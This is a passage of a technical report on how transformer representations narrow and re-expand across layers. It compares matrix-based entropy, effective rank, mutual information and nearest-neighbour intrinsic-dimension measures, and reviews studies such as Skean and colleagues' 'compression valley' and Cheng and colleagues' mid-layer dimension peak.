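# Compression and information loss in the middle layers of transformers

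## What narrowing means and how it is measured

A large language model predicts how a text continues. Nearly all such models are transformers, neural networks that pass the text through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Between layers, the model holds the text as vectors (lists of numbers), one for each token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark). In many models, by several common measures, these vectors concentrate along a few shared directions partway up the stack, then spread out again before the output. Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, described this pattern as a "compression valley" and found it more pronounced in models that predict text from left to right than in BERT, an older model whose layers process the whole passage at once.

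Researchers disagree about what the dip means. Some think it is efficient compression, in which the model keeps the information useful for prediction and drops the rest. Others suspect it is harmful because the middle layers lose information about the text or leave some of their capacity unused. Still others attribute it to a single token, usually the first, whose vector grows so large that it dominates the measures. Researchers also use "rank", "compression" and "loss" in several senses, so this report gives the formulas before discussing these views.

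### The residual stream

Decoder-only transformers, the dominant kind today, predict each token from the tokens before it. An embedding table supplies a starting vector for every token. The length of that vector, d, is the width of the model: 1,024 in the small model Qwen3-0.6B, and sometimes tens of thousands in large ones. From there on the model keeps one running vector per token position, and every layer adds something to it:

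x(l+1) = x(l) + update(l)

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the original embedding plus everything earlier layers have added.

Each layer makes two additions. *Thinking Outside the Box* (2026) gives them in compact form for token position i:

x̃i = xi + Attn(x1, …, xi)

xi at the next layer = x̃i + MLP(x̃i)

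The first addition comes from attention, which takes a weighted average of material from other positions. Attention is causal here, meaning that position i can draw only on positions 1 to i. The second comes from an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at position i into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token.

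The equations omit a rescaling step that matters a good deal for measurement. In most current models, each sublayer works on a rescaled copy of the residual stream. A common method, RMSNorm, divides a vector by the root mean square of its d entries, then multiplies each entry by a learned constant. Doubling a vector therefore does not change the sublayer's input. The stream itself stays unscaled, and one token's vector can be thousands of times longer than its neighbours', so measurements of the raw stream include differences in length that the next sublayer never receives. Length still has an effect, because an update of a given size changes the direction of a short vector much more than that of a long one.

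A network that only adds to its residual stream can still lose information, because an update may be the negative of something already there. Elhage and colleagues write that information persists in the stream unless a later layer actively deletes it, and they report hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by writing negative copies, which frees space.

### Every layer is a cut

The representation matrix X(l) contains the residual stream vectors at layer l, one row per token. In a standard model, everything above layer l depends on the input only through this matrix. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) calls the residual stream the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions.

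Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the full argument in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*. The attention sublayer computes its queries, keys and values (the quantities that decide where attention goes and what it carries) by applying fixed weights to the normalised rows of X(l). The MLP then applies fixed weights to the result. So X(l) determines X(l+1), and so on up to the output probabilities. They also tested this on six models with between 135 million and 4 billion parameters by patching residual stream vectors from one task's run into another's. At every layer, the divergence between the patched run's output distribution and that of the run supplying the vectors was exactly zero. This result follows from the architecture, so the experiment mostly confirms that the software matches the equations.

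Each layer is thus a cut between input and output. If two texts produce the same X(l), no later layer can tell them apart.

The cut consists of all the rows together. The last token's vector alone is not a cut, because attention in a later layer can still retrieve information from other positions. A fact about the text that is missing from one row at layer 15 may be in another row, so a study of single vectors can find a "loss" when the model as a whole still has the information. In designs that share keys and values across layers, a late layer may also use quantities from an earlier residual stream, so the representation matrix alone no longer separates input from output.

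### The singular value spectrum

A representation matrix with n rows and d columns is a set of n points in d-dimensional space, and its singular values describe how those points spread around the origin. The square of the largest singular value, σ1², is the sum of the points' squared coordinates along the direction that makes this sum largest. The next, σ2², is the largest such sum among directions perpendicular to the first, and each later one is the largest among directions perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The σ² add up to the sum of the rows' squared lengths, so a row a hundred times longer than the others contributes ten thousand times as much to the total as each of the others.

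The exact rank is the number of singular values that are not zero. It is a poor guide in practice, because a direction with a strength of one millionth counts as much as the strongest. The measures in this literature start instead from shares of the total:

pi = σi² / (σ1² + σ2² + … + σr²)

Here r is the exact rank. Anisotropy is the first share, p1. Matrix-based entropy is the Shannon entropy of all the shares:

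H = −(p1 log p1 + p2 log p2 + … + pr log pr)

The entropy H is zero when all the strength is in one direction and log r when all r directions are equally strong. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses these two formulas. Skean and colleagues start from a family of entropies with an adjustable order and typically set the order to one, which gives the same H. The compression valley is the fall and later recovery of H across the middle layers.

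Since r can't exceed the smaller of n and d, a 30-token prompt has an entropy of at most log 30, however wide the model is. Raw entropy values for prompts of different lengths are therefore not comparable.

What H measures also depends on what the rows represent. If each row is a token from a single prompt, H measures how much the tokens differ, which Skean and colleagues call prompt entropy. To compute what they call dataset entropy, they average the token vectors within each prompt and use each average as a row, so H measures how much the prompts differ. A model could give similar vectors to all the tokens in a prompt and still give very different vectors to different prompts. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use one row per token.

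All of these measures count straight directions. A cloud of points along a winding curve may need dozens of them, although one coordinate is enough to describe it locally. The number of coordinates needed locally is called the intrinsic dimension.

### One spectrum and three answers

Entropy is hard to picture, so people often take its exponential, called the effective rank, and read it as a soft count of the directions in use. People use two versions of this number under the same name.

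The original definition of effective rank comes from signal processing. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, scaled the singular values, not their squares, to sum to one, and took the exponential of the entropy of those shares. They proved that the result lies between 1 and the exact rank, and that it doesn't change when the whole matrix is multiplied by a constant. In their four-by-four example, the effective rank falls as the correlation between the entries grows, while the exact rank stays at four.

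Consider a matrix with singular values 10, 1, 1 and 1.

| Measure | Shares | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Exact rank | none needed | 4 |
| Effective rank, σ scaled | 0.769, then 0.077 three times | 2.21 |
| Effective rank, σ² scaled | 0.971, then 0.0097 three times | 1.18 |

All three measures give 4 for the spectrum (1, 1, 1, 1). If only the first value rises to 10, the squared effective rank drops to 1.18, the anisotropy is 0.971, and the matrix-based entropy is about 0.16 nats. By the squared version, the cloud is now very nearly a line, although the other three directions are as strong as before. A fall in these measures can therefore mean either that most directions shrank or that one of them grew.

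Squaring always exaggerates the lead of the strongest direction, so the order in the table holds for every spectrum. The squared version is never larger than Roy and Vetterli's, which is never larger than the exact rank. Theorem 1 in the preprint by Skean and colleagues reverses the order of the first two, placing effective rank, which they attribute to Roy and Vetterli, at or below the exponential of matrix-based entropy. For the spectrum above, that would put 2.21 below 1.18.

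The proof in the appendix wrongly assumes that the σ and the σ² both sum to one while each σ² is the square of its σ, which is only possible for a matrix of rank one. If the σ sum to one and several are above zero, their squares sum to less than one. Rescaling the squares to sum to one raises the largest share (here from 0.769 to 0.971), but the proof requires it to fall. Using σ² on both sides makes the two quantities equal and the theorem trivially true. The error doesn't affect the entropies that Skean and colleagues measured, because they computed those directly from the definition.

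Recent work still mixes up the two versions. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) cites Roy and Vetterli for effective rank but scales the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which are squared quantities. Tokui, Yamaguchi and Kobayashi (2026), in *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval*, scale σ, but they average the spectra over 300 examples and three training runs before computing the entropy, which generally gives a different number from averaging the effective ranks.

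In a real model, the gap can be very large. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (Wang, 2026) computes both versions for Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 28 layers and a width of 1,024, using about 31,000 tokens as rows.

| Vectors measured | Share of strongest direction | Effective rank, σ² | Effective rank, σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 14, raw | 99.5% | 1.06 | 120 |
| Last layer, raw | 13.4% | 193 | 771 |
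| Layer 14, every token scaled to equal length | 5.8% | 309 | 718 |
| Last layer, every token scaled to equal length | 13.1% | 192 | 765 |

On the raw vectors, the middle of the network looks far narrower than the end, and the squared version of the measure reduces it to a single direction. If every token's vector is first rescaled to the same length, the squared version reverses the order, with layer 14 wider than the last layer, while the unsquared version puts the two nearly level. Wang traces the raw result to massive activations, which are extremely large values in the vectors of a few tokens. The comparison shows that the claim "the middle layers have low rank" is incomplete without the formula and scaling used. It covers only one middle layer of one small model, so it doesn't show that narrowing in the middle layers generally disappears under rescaling.

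The spectrum can also be computed with or without first subtracting the average vector, a step called centring. Wang's σ² column is centred and the σ column is not. Centring hardly matters at layer 14, since the centred σ version is 121, but it can matter elsewhere. When Wang damaged the model by fine-tuning it at too high a learning rate, the centred σ version fell in all three runs, while the uncentred version rose in two of them.

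### Mutual information

Spectral measures describe the shape of a cloud. Whether the cloud still identifies the text it came from is a question for information theory.

The mutual information between an input X and a representation Z is the reduction in uncertainty about X that comes from knowing Z:

I(X; Z) = H(X) − H(X | Z)

Here H(X) is the Shannon entropy of the input, and H(X | Z) is the uncertainty about X that remains once Z is known. Suppose X is one of four equally likely prompts, so H(X) is 2 bits. The mutual information is 2 bits if Z identifies the prompt and 1 bit if Z only narrows it down to two.

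With fixed weights and no random noise, a transformer's internal vectors are a deterministic function of the tokens. *Sequential KV Cache Compression via Probabilistic Language Tries* (2026) makes this point for keys and values, and it also holds for the residual stream. Because tokens are discrete, the vectors can take only countably many values, so Shannon entropy applies without the complications of continuous variables. The mutual information between the input and the vectors then equals the input's full entropy, H(X), exactly when the map is injective, meaning that no two possible inputs produce the same vectors.

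The spacing of those outputs does not affect the mutual information. If a model maps four equally likely prompts to the points 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a straight line, the representation matrix, with one row per prompt, has rank one and a matrix-based entropy of zero, which is the most extreme narrowing possible. The mutual information is still the full 2 bits. Another theorem of Skean and colleagues bounds I(X; Z) from above by an entropy H(Z), which they interpret as dataset-level matrix-based entropy. The bound is correct for Shannon entropy, but this example shows that it fails for matrix-based entropy.

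The data processing inequality states that if Z depends on X only through Y, then I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y), so processing Y cannot add information about X. In a transformer, each layer's whole representation matrix depends on the input only through the previous layer's matrix. The information the matrix carries about the input, or about the true next token, can therefore never increase from one layer to the next.

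Matrix-based entropy rises again in the later layers, so the compression valley can't be a graph of mutual information. Later layers can spread the vectors out, but they can't recover information about the text that the middle layers destroyed. Anything the final layers use must have passed through the middle layers in some form. This limit doesn't apply to a single token's vector, which can gain information through attention.

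### Four things that "loss" can mean

The most severe kind of loss is a collision, in which two different texts produce exactly the same representation matrix. The model must treat them alike from that layer on. In exact arithmetic, mutual information with the input can fall only through collisions. Effective rank doesn't show whether collisions occur. It can be low when there are none, as with the points on the line, and high when two texts coincide but thousands of others lie far apart.

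Computers store numbers at finite precision, so texts whose representations differ in exact arithmetic can end up too close to separate. In bfloat16, a number format common in language models, neighbouring values near 1,000 are 4 apart, so 1,000 and 1,001 are stored as the same number. The spectrum is again an unreliable guide, because rounding error is relative to the size of each entry, and a huge value in one coordinate does not by itself blur a small value in another. Whether particular texts can be separated depends on how far apart their representations are compared with the rounding error.

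Information can also be present but unusable by the layers above the cut, whose fixed weights limit what they can extract. Similarly, an encrypted message contains everything in the original, but someone without the key learns nothing from it. Mutual information includes information that those layers can't extract, whereas usable information measures only how much a specified class of decoders can extract.

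Unused capacity is a separate problem from information loss, because a model can leave capacity unused and still keep everything about the text. Elhage and colleagues compare the dimensions of the residual stream to memory or bandwidth, and they expect demand for them to be high. A single MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by the middle of a 50-layer model, about a hundred neurons per dimension could already have written to the stream. If the middle layers left most directions unused, the model would be wasting a scarce resource. Effective rank comes closest to measuring this, but the model may still use a weak direction. In the spectrum (10, 1, 1, 1), the three weak directions together hold under 3% of the squared total, but a later layer with large weights on them could still depend on all three.

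## How dimensionality changes from layer to layer

Skean and colleagues give the most detailed account of the compression valley. Their main example is the language model Pythia-410M. They ran Wikipedia passages of at least 30 tokens through the model and computed each passage's matrix-based entropy at every layer, using a matrix with one row per token. The entropy falls steeply in the middle of the network and recovers towards the output.

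Later work describes the same shape. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that entropy falls into the middle layers, reaches its low point at roughly 40 to 60% of the depth, and starts to rise again in that same range. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) measures the effective rank of the covariance between token positions, with σ² scaled, and also finds a bottleneck followed by re-expansion.

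### What makes the valley deeper

Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the larger ones have deeper valleys. Training also deepens the valley. Skean and colleagues followed Pythia-410M through all 143,000 training steps and found that entropy in the middle layers fell steadily, while the earliest layers changed little after the initial phase.

In one test, a random token from the same prompt replaced each token with probability p, which filled the text with repeats. As p rose, entropy in the middle layers dropped sharply. Some drop is unavoidable, because copies of a token enter the first layer as identical vectors. When the replacements came from the whole vocabulary instead, entropy rose, mostly in the first few layers.

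Skean and colleagues measured entropy after each step within a layer: the normalisation before attention, the attention output, the MLP output, and the sums that go back into the residual stream. They found that compression is often only mild before each addition and that the marked drop in entropy appears after it. They concluded that the residual connections filter out noise.

The drop could also occur without any filtering. If the stream already has one very strong direction and a sublayer adds a modest update spread over many directions, the sum is still narrow by this measure, even though the update removed nothing. The normalised copy that attention receives is also only mildly compressed. It contains the same tokens as the stream, just centred and rescaled, so differences in scale probably account for much of the drop. Wang's measurements on Qwen3-0.6B support this, since the narrowing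 at layer 14 disappeared once all token vectors had the same length.

### Training objective and architecture

Not all transformers have this valley. In BERT-base, entropy stays high in every layer. BERT is trained to fill in masked words, and each of its tokens can draw on the whole passage, whereas Pythia is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token from the ones before it.

Skean and colleagues found a similar divide among image models. AIM, which predicts the next patch of an image from earlier patches, has an entropy valley. The four other vision transformers they examined change more steadily with depth. These models learn from labels, from masked patches or by matching altered versions of an image. Skean and colleagues conclude that autoregressive training drives the valley, whatever the type of data.

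This is plausible, but the models being compared differ in several ways. BERT differs from Pythia in its attention pattern as well as its objective, and it normalises the residual stream after every addition, which prevents any token's vector from growing far longer than the rest. The evidence from AIM comes from a single model.

Like Pythia, Mamba is a language model trained to predict the next token, but it replaces attention with a running state that it updates token by token. According to the preprint's main text, Mamba's curves are flatter than Pythia's, but according to the caption of the main comparison, both change sharply. If the main text is right, autoregressive training is not enough to produce a strong valley.

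Llama 3 8B can be compared with two versions adapted to produce text embeddings, both of which let tokens attend in both directions. The version with only unsupervised adaptation has higher prompt entropy than the original, while the one with additional supervised training has lower entropy, so the direction of attention alone does not determine entropy. Further training can also change entropy. Qwen 2.5-Math, which had additional training on mathematics and step-by-step reasoning, keeps higher entropy than the base Qwen 2.5.

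### Anisotropy

Anisotropy tends to rise where entropy falls. If the anisotropy is p1 and there are r directions, entropy is highest when the remaining directions are equally strong, so

H ≤ −p1 log p1 − (1 − p1) log(1 − p1) + (1 − p1) log(r − 1)

In Wang's figures for Qwen3-0.6B, this limit is tight at layer 14, where an anisotropy of 99.5% caps the squared effective rank at about 1.07 and the measured value is 1.06. In the last layer, an anisotropy of 13.4% allows up to about 600, and the measured value is 193. Anisotropy therefore nearly determines the entropy in the middle of this model but constrains it much less near the output.

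Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a single token vector with a large enough norm can produce both a valley in entropy and a peak in anisotropy, so the two are not independent evidence of narrowing.

### Counting dimensions from nearest neighbours

Measures of intrinsic dimension give different results. They use the distances between neighbouring points, so they describe the point cloud locally and do not require it to be flat.

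The most common estimator, TwoNN, uses two distances per point. For each row, let r1 be the distance to the nearest other row and r2 the distance to the second nearest, and take the ratio μ = r2 / r1. Suppose the points lie on a d-dimensional surface and their density is nearly constant within this small neighbourhood. The first neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r2. The volume of that ball grows as the d-th power of its radius, so the chance that the first neighbour lies within r2/m is (1/m)^d. This gives

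P(μ > m) = m^(−d)

On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points. In ten dimensions, this happens for about one point in a thousand. Ratios close to 1 therefore indicate a high dimension. Maximum likelihood turns N ratios into an estimate:

d = N / (log μ1 + log μ2 + … + log μN)

Adding the same vector to every row doesn't change the distances between rows, and multiplying every row by the same constant doesn't change the ratios of those distances. One very large row can dominate a spectrum, but here it contributes only one ratio among thousands.

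The main weakness of this method is noise, because the two nearest neighbours may be so close that random variation hides the shape of the surface and inflates the estimate. An extension called GRIDE compares the distances to the 2k-th and k-th neighbours instead. Noise distorts the estimate when k is small and curvature distorts it when k is large, so researchers try several values and look for a range where the estimate is stable. Texts are also discrete and do not strictly form a smooth surface, so the estimate gives the dimension a surface would have if the points had come from one.

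### Curved clouds and stretched clouds

Local dimension can be higher or lower than linear dimension. Curvature makes the linear dimension higher. *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation* (2024) gives the example of points on a globe, which span three linear dimensions but can be located with only latitude and longitude.

Stretching can have the opposite effect, lowering measures that weight directions by strength. For example, a cloud with 20 directions might have singular values of 30 for the first and 1 for each of the others. The first direction then holds 97.9% of the squared total, so the squared effective rank is only 1.18. Yet close neighbours still differ along all 20 directions, and with enough points a nearest-neighbour estimator would give a value near 20. A curved cloud can also be stretched this way, so it can have both one dominant linear direction and a high local dimension.

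### A peak in the middle layers

Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, applied TwoNN to two families of transformers, one trained on proteins and the other on images. They took vectors from each block after its first normalisation step and averaged them over the sequence, so each averaged vector represents a whole protein or image.

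The ESM-2 protein models learn by filling in masked amino acids. Their intrinsic dimension rises in the first third of the network to about 20, 25 and 32 for the models with 35 million, 650 million and 3 billion parameters. It then falls to between 5 and 7 over a long plateau and climbs again near the output. The iGPT image models predict pixels one at a time. Their intrinsic dimension peaks at about 25 to 32, then drops to about 22 at 40% of the depth. The two larger iGPT models have a second, shallower peak in later layers.

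These profiles count against the idea that autoregressive training causes narrowing. Dimensionality falls far more in the middle layers of the masked protein models than in those of the autoregressive image models, which narrow only moderately. Because proteins and images are very different data, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training objective. It does show that a model attending in both directions can narrow strongly in the middle, by a local measure of dimensionality.

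The main study of language models is *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024). It tested OPT-6.7B, Llama-3-8B, Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B and Mistral-7B, which all have 32 layers and a width of 4,096. The inputs were 20-token sequences from books, Wikipedia and the Pile, a large mixed collection of text. Each dimensionality estimate used 10,000 vectors, one from the last token of each sequence, because only that token can draw on the whole sequence.

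All five models have a peak in intrinsic dimension. In four of them it begins around layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20. In OPT it lasts from about layer 17 to layer 23. A second peak near the output is usually smaller than the first, but in OLMo it is just as high. The estimates are in the tens, far below the models' width. Cheng and colleagues used GRIDE, usually with k near 32, and halving or doubling k made little difference. They got very similar results when they retested Pythia and OPT with sequences of 128 tokens.

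Their controls suggest that the peak depends on learned processing of language. When they shuffled the tokens of each corpus, which preserves word frequencies but destroys grammar and meaning, the dimension stayed low in every layer. Untrained models had no peak. In Pythia, the dimension profile grew higher and more sharply peaked over training, which also deepens the entropy valley.

Models with an earlier peak also tended to predict the next token better. Across the 15 combinations of model and corpus, the layer where the peak starts had a rank correlation of 0.65 with prediction error. A higher peak went with lower error, but that correlation was weaker (−0.46) and could be due to chance. The sample is small, and three results from the same model are not independent.

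These findings do not contradict the entropy valley, because the two measures use matrices with different rows. Prompt entropy measures how much the tokens of one text differ, while these intrinsic dimension profiles describe how texts differ from one another. The tokens within each prompt can become more alike while the texts vary along more dimensions. Because of the different rows, the prompt-entropy matrix also includes the first token, while a matrix built only from the last tokens of multi-token sequences does not.

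### Newer models

Several studies confirm the peak in other language models. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* (2026) applied TwoNN to the last tokens of 100-word Wikipedia sequences. In every model it tested, dimension peaks in the middle layers, and in OLMo, Pythia and Qwen it peaks again later. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) profiled six models from three families, including the small GPT-2, and found that dimension rises in the early layers and falls towards the output. The peak values were all about 19 to 22, although the models' widths ranged from 768 to 2,048.

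The height of the peak varies across models. In a wider set of open-weight models, *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models* (2025) found peaks from 5 to 38. Cheng and colleagues found that the peak grows with model size in Pythia, though not in proportion to width.

The evidence is more mixed for mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has several alternative MLPs and sends each token through only a few of them. *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports a TwoNN profile that rises through the early layers, peaks in the middle-to-deep part of the network and declines gradually near the output. The pattern is already visible early in training. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), however, describes its estimates as stable across layers. Its aim was to estimate one typical dimension for each dataset (children's stories, Wikipedia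 and web pages) from the middle layers, so depth was not its main focus.

Some current models also mix types of attention. In the 0.6-billion-parameter models of Tokui and colleagues, three of every four layers limit each token's attention to a window of 512 tokens, and the rest use full attention. They measured effective rank, with σ scaled, in the full-attention layers, using the tokens of 32,000-token prompts as rows. They varied the number and width of the parallel attention heads while keeping the total number of parameters fixed. Models with fewer, wider heads generally had higher effective rank in the intermediate layers, mainly layers 7 to 19.

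The final pretraining losses, which measure next-token error, differed by only about 0.005 between these designs. A model's effective rank in the middle layers can therefore change substantially while its average prediction error barely changes. But the models with wider heads retrieved information from long texts more accurately, so average error may not reflect differences that matter for some tasks.

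One newer measure decreases through the layers of BERT-base and of a small Qwen model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, with no peak or valley. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026) introduces the measure, which is derived by applying TwoNN to a statistical model of token vectors.

The table compares the profiles with the clearest choice of rows.

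| Study | Model | Rows | Measure | Result in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | Pythia-410M | Tokens of one prompt | Matrix-based entropy | Deep valley |
| Skean and colleagues | BERT-base | Tokens of one prompt | Matrix-based entropy | Stays high |
| Valeriani and colleagues | ESM-2 | One average per protein | TwoNN | Early peak of 20–32, then a plateau at 5–7 |
| Valeriani and colleagues | iGPT | One average per image | TwoNN | Early peak of 25–32, then about 22 |
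| Cheng and colleagues | Five language models | Last token of each text | GRIDE | Peak |
| *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena* | Several language models | Last token of each text | TwoNN | Peak |

### Both kinds of measure on the same activations

The entropy studies and the intrinsic dimension studies use different formulas and choose different rows, so the table doesn't show which difference matters more. Two studies apply linear and local measures to the same vectors.

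Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, tested Pythia models from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. The main inputs were 17-word sentences generated from a fixed template with 12 variable words. By tying neighbouring words together, they reduced the number of free choices from 12 to as few as 3. Each data point was the model's representation of a sentence's last token. They measured local dimensionality with TwoNN, and linear dimensionality as the number of principal components (perpendicular directions, ordered from most to least variance) needed to cover 99% of the variance.

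Both measures were higher when the sentences had more free choices. But the linear count grew in proportion to the model's width and reached the order of a thousand, while TwoNN stayed in the tens. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the words within each sentence, TwoNN fell and the linear count rose. In seven of the nine models, the linear count had a rank correlation of at least 0.86 with the compressed file size of the dataset, but TwoNN had no significant correlation with file size. Lee and colleagues conclude that linear dimension follows the surface variety of the text, while local dimension follows its meaning.

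This helps explain why disordered text raised prompt entropy in Skean and colleagues' study, which used random tokens, but lowered intrinsic dimension in Lee and colleagues', which used shuffled text. The two studies are only loosely comparable, because random tokens introduce new words and shuffling only rearranges existing ones. A count of the directions needed to explain 99% of the variance also includes many weak ones that barely affect entropy.

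Lee and colleagues tried a second linear measure, the participation ratio:

PR = (σ1² + σ2² + …)² / (σ1⁴ + σ2⁴ + …)

It gives the strongest directions even more weight than the squared effective rank does. In their data it came out below TwoNN, which is possible because a weighted count of linear directions can be smaller than the local dimension. The stretched cloud described earlier has a local dimension of 20, but its participation ratio is 1.04 and its 99% count is 11. They called their result nonsensical because a surface cannot have more dimensions than the flat space that contains it, but that rule applies to the full number of linear directions. The result also shows how much two linear measures can differ on the same vectors.

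Cheng and Antonello (2024), in *Evidence from fMRI Supports a Two-Phase Abstraction Process in Language Models*, compared all three types of measure across layers. Their rows were the last tokens of 10,000 contexts of 20 words each. They also measured how well each layer's activations predicted the brain activity of three people listening to podcasts. The intermediate layers, such as layer 17 in OPT-1.3B and layer 13 in Pythia-6.9B, predicted it best. The next table gives the correlation across layers between this prediction score and each measure of dimension.

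| Measure | OPT-125M | OPT-1.3B | OPT-13B | Pythia-6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIDE | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| Principal components, 99% of variance | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| Participation ratio | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 | −0.05 |

In the OPT models, all three measures closely follow the brain score, so they must rise and fall broadly together. Even the participation ratio, which depends mostly on the strongest directions, is high where the brain score is high. A linear formula therefore does not always produce a valley in the middle layers, and can produce a peak when the rows are last tokens. The choice of rows is thus an important part of the contrast between the two literatures.

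The result still depends on the formula in Pythia-6.9B, where the participation ratio is unrelated to the brain score but the other two measures follow it closely. One or a few directions may have so much variance in this model that the participation ratio barely reflects the rest of the spectrum. Cheng and Antonello do not identify the cause. They also did not repeat the measurements with one row per token, which would show whether the layers where dimensionality peaks across texts are also where it dips within each text.

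## The case for efficient compression

An MP3 file is much smaller than the original recording because it leaves out frequencies that listeners can't hear. In *Learning Is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) argue that language models learn in a similar way, keeping only the information in their training data that serves their objective. Skean and colleagues apply the same idea to a model's layers, arguing that the middle layers filter out low-level noise and keep what matters about the text, and that the compression valley reflects this filtering. The first claim is about change over training and the second is about change from layer to layer, so evidence for one does not necessarily support the other.

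### The information bottleneck

Both groups draw on the information bottleneck, the principle that a good representation keeps what predicts the target and drops the rest of the input. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999) introduced it in *The information bottleneck method*, using speech as an example. A transcript has far lower entropy than the sound wave, so anyone who needs only the words can discard most of the signal. What is relevant depends on the target, so someone trying to identify the speaker would need to keep different parts of the signal.

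The method looks for the representation that minimises

I(X; Z) − β I(Y; Z)

Here X is the input, Z is its representation and Y is the target. The first term is a penalty equal to the amount of information Z keeps about X. The second is a reward for the information Z provides about Y, and β sets the weight of that reward. At β = 0, the best solution is to give every input the same representation. As β grows, the best representation keeps finer detail.

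Suppose a model receives one of four equally likely prompts. Two are different wordings of a question whose answer is Paris, and the other two are different wordings of a question whose answer is Rome.

| Representation | I(X; Z) | I(Y; Z) | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps all four prompts apart | 2 bits | 1 bit | 2 − β |
| Merges the two wordings of each question | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 − β |
| Merges all four prompts | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 |

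At every value of β, merging the two wordings is better than keeping all four prompts separate. When β is above 1, it is also better than merging everything, so the best representation discards the wording and keeps the answer.

In the general solution, the probability that input x receives representation z is proportional to

p(z) exp(−β D)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ, between the target's distribution given x and its distribution given z. Features of the input matter only through the predictions they lead to. Two inputs with identical predictions get the same treatment however different they look, and at moderate β, inputs with slightly different predictions partly merge as well.

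In a transformer, however, a vector in the middle of the network contributes to more than the next token, because later positions can retrieve information from it through attention. If the user later asks the model to repeat the question, the question's exact wording becomes relevant. A model that must handle every kind of continuation may have little information it can safely discard.

In this theory, discarding information also means merging inputs, but a narrow cloud can keep every input distinct, as in the earlier example of prompts placed along a straight line. The valley therefore supports the bottleneck account only if inputs become harder to tell apart as the cloud narrows.

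### Middle layers on embedding tasks

The main evidence that narrow layers are good comes from text embeddings, which are single vectors that represent whole texts. Skean and colleagues took embeddings from every layer of several models and tested them on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark. The tasks include classifying texts, grouping scientific papers by subject, finding duplicate questions and rating how similar two sentences are.

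In nearly every task, some middle layer did better than the last layer. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the halfway point. The comparison slightly favours the middle layers because it sets the best of many against one fixed layer, and this bias matters more for a gain of 2% than for one of 16%.

They then compared the task scores with several measures of each layer in Pythia-410M. These included prompt entropy, the curvature of the path from one token vector to the next, and InfoNCE and DiME, which measure whether two altered copies of a text (with typing errors, for example) can still be recognised as a pair. All the measures were strongly associated with the scores, and the associations for DiME, curvature and InfoNCE were among the strongest. The rank correlations were negative for every measure except InfoNCE, so layers with lower entropy tended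 to score higher, as the compression view predicts.

Image models provide some support too. AIM is the only one of the five vision transformers with an entropy valley in its middle layers, and the only one whose accuracy peaks there. Accuracy in the other four rises all the way to the last layer.

### Whether narrowness makes a layer useful

These correlations compare layers within a single model. Neighbouring layers hold much the same residual stream, so they are not independent observations. Any two quantities that rise or dip in the middle will correlate strongly, whether or not one affects the other.

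Middle layers could also give the best embeddings, whatever their spectrum, because the layers on either side have specific weaknesses. The first few layers have combined little information from different tokens. The last layer has to produce scores for the next token, and Skean and colleagues note that it can become overly specialised for this. This explanation also fits AIM, whose last layer predicts image patches. It fits BEiT less well, because BEiT also learns by predicting missing patches, yet its last layer gives its best embeddings.

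The other language models give stronger reasons for doubt. Mamba's middle layers outperform its last layer, although its entropy valley may be weaker than Pythia's. BERT is a clearer case because it has no valley, yet one of its middle layers still gives better embeddings than the last. The middle layers can therefore be the most useful without an entropy valley.

Better embedding quality does not always come with lower entropy, either. Both adapted versions of Llama 3 8B produce vectors that are more stable under small changes to the text, but prompt entropy rose in one and fell in the other.

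Skean and colleagues suggest that Qwen 2.5-Math keeps more entropy because it preserves context for multi-step reasoning, but they attribute Pythia's low entropy to filtering out noise. Both could be true, since different tasks need different amounts of detail. But if high and low entropy can each be useful, a layer's entropy does not by itself predict how good the layer will be.

Another problem is that prompt entropy measures variation within a text, while most of these tasks depend on how well a representation separates one text from another. The mid-network peak in intrinsic dimension across texts could explain the good embeddings at least as well as the narrowing within each text.

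Skean and colleagues leave the cause of the narrowing to future research. Their results show that a layer can be narrow by one measure and still hold a great deal of usable information about the text. This rules out the simplest version of the claim that narrow layers are damaged, but it doesn't show that the narrowing helped.

### The dispute over compression in training

Researchers had argued for years about whether neural networks compress their inputs at all. In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small networks on 4,096 input patterns of 12 binary values each. The labeling rule divided the patterns into 64 groups and treated all members of a group alike. An ideal representation could therefore use 6 bits or fewer, instead of the 12 needed to identify a pattern, without losing any information about the label.

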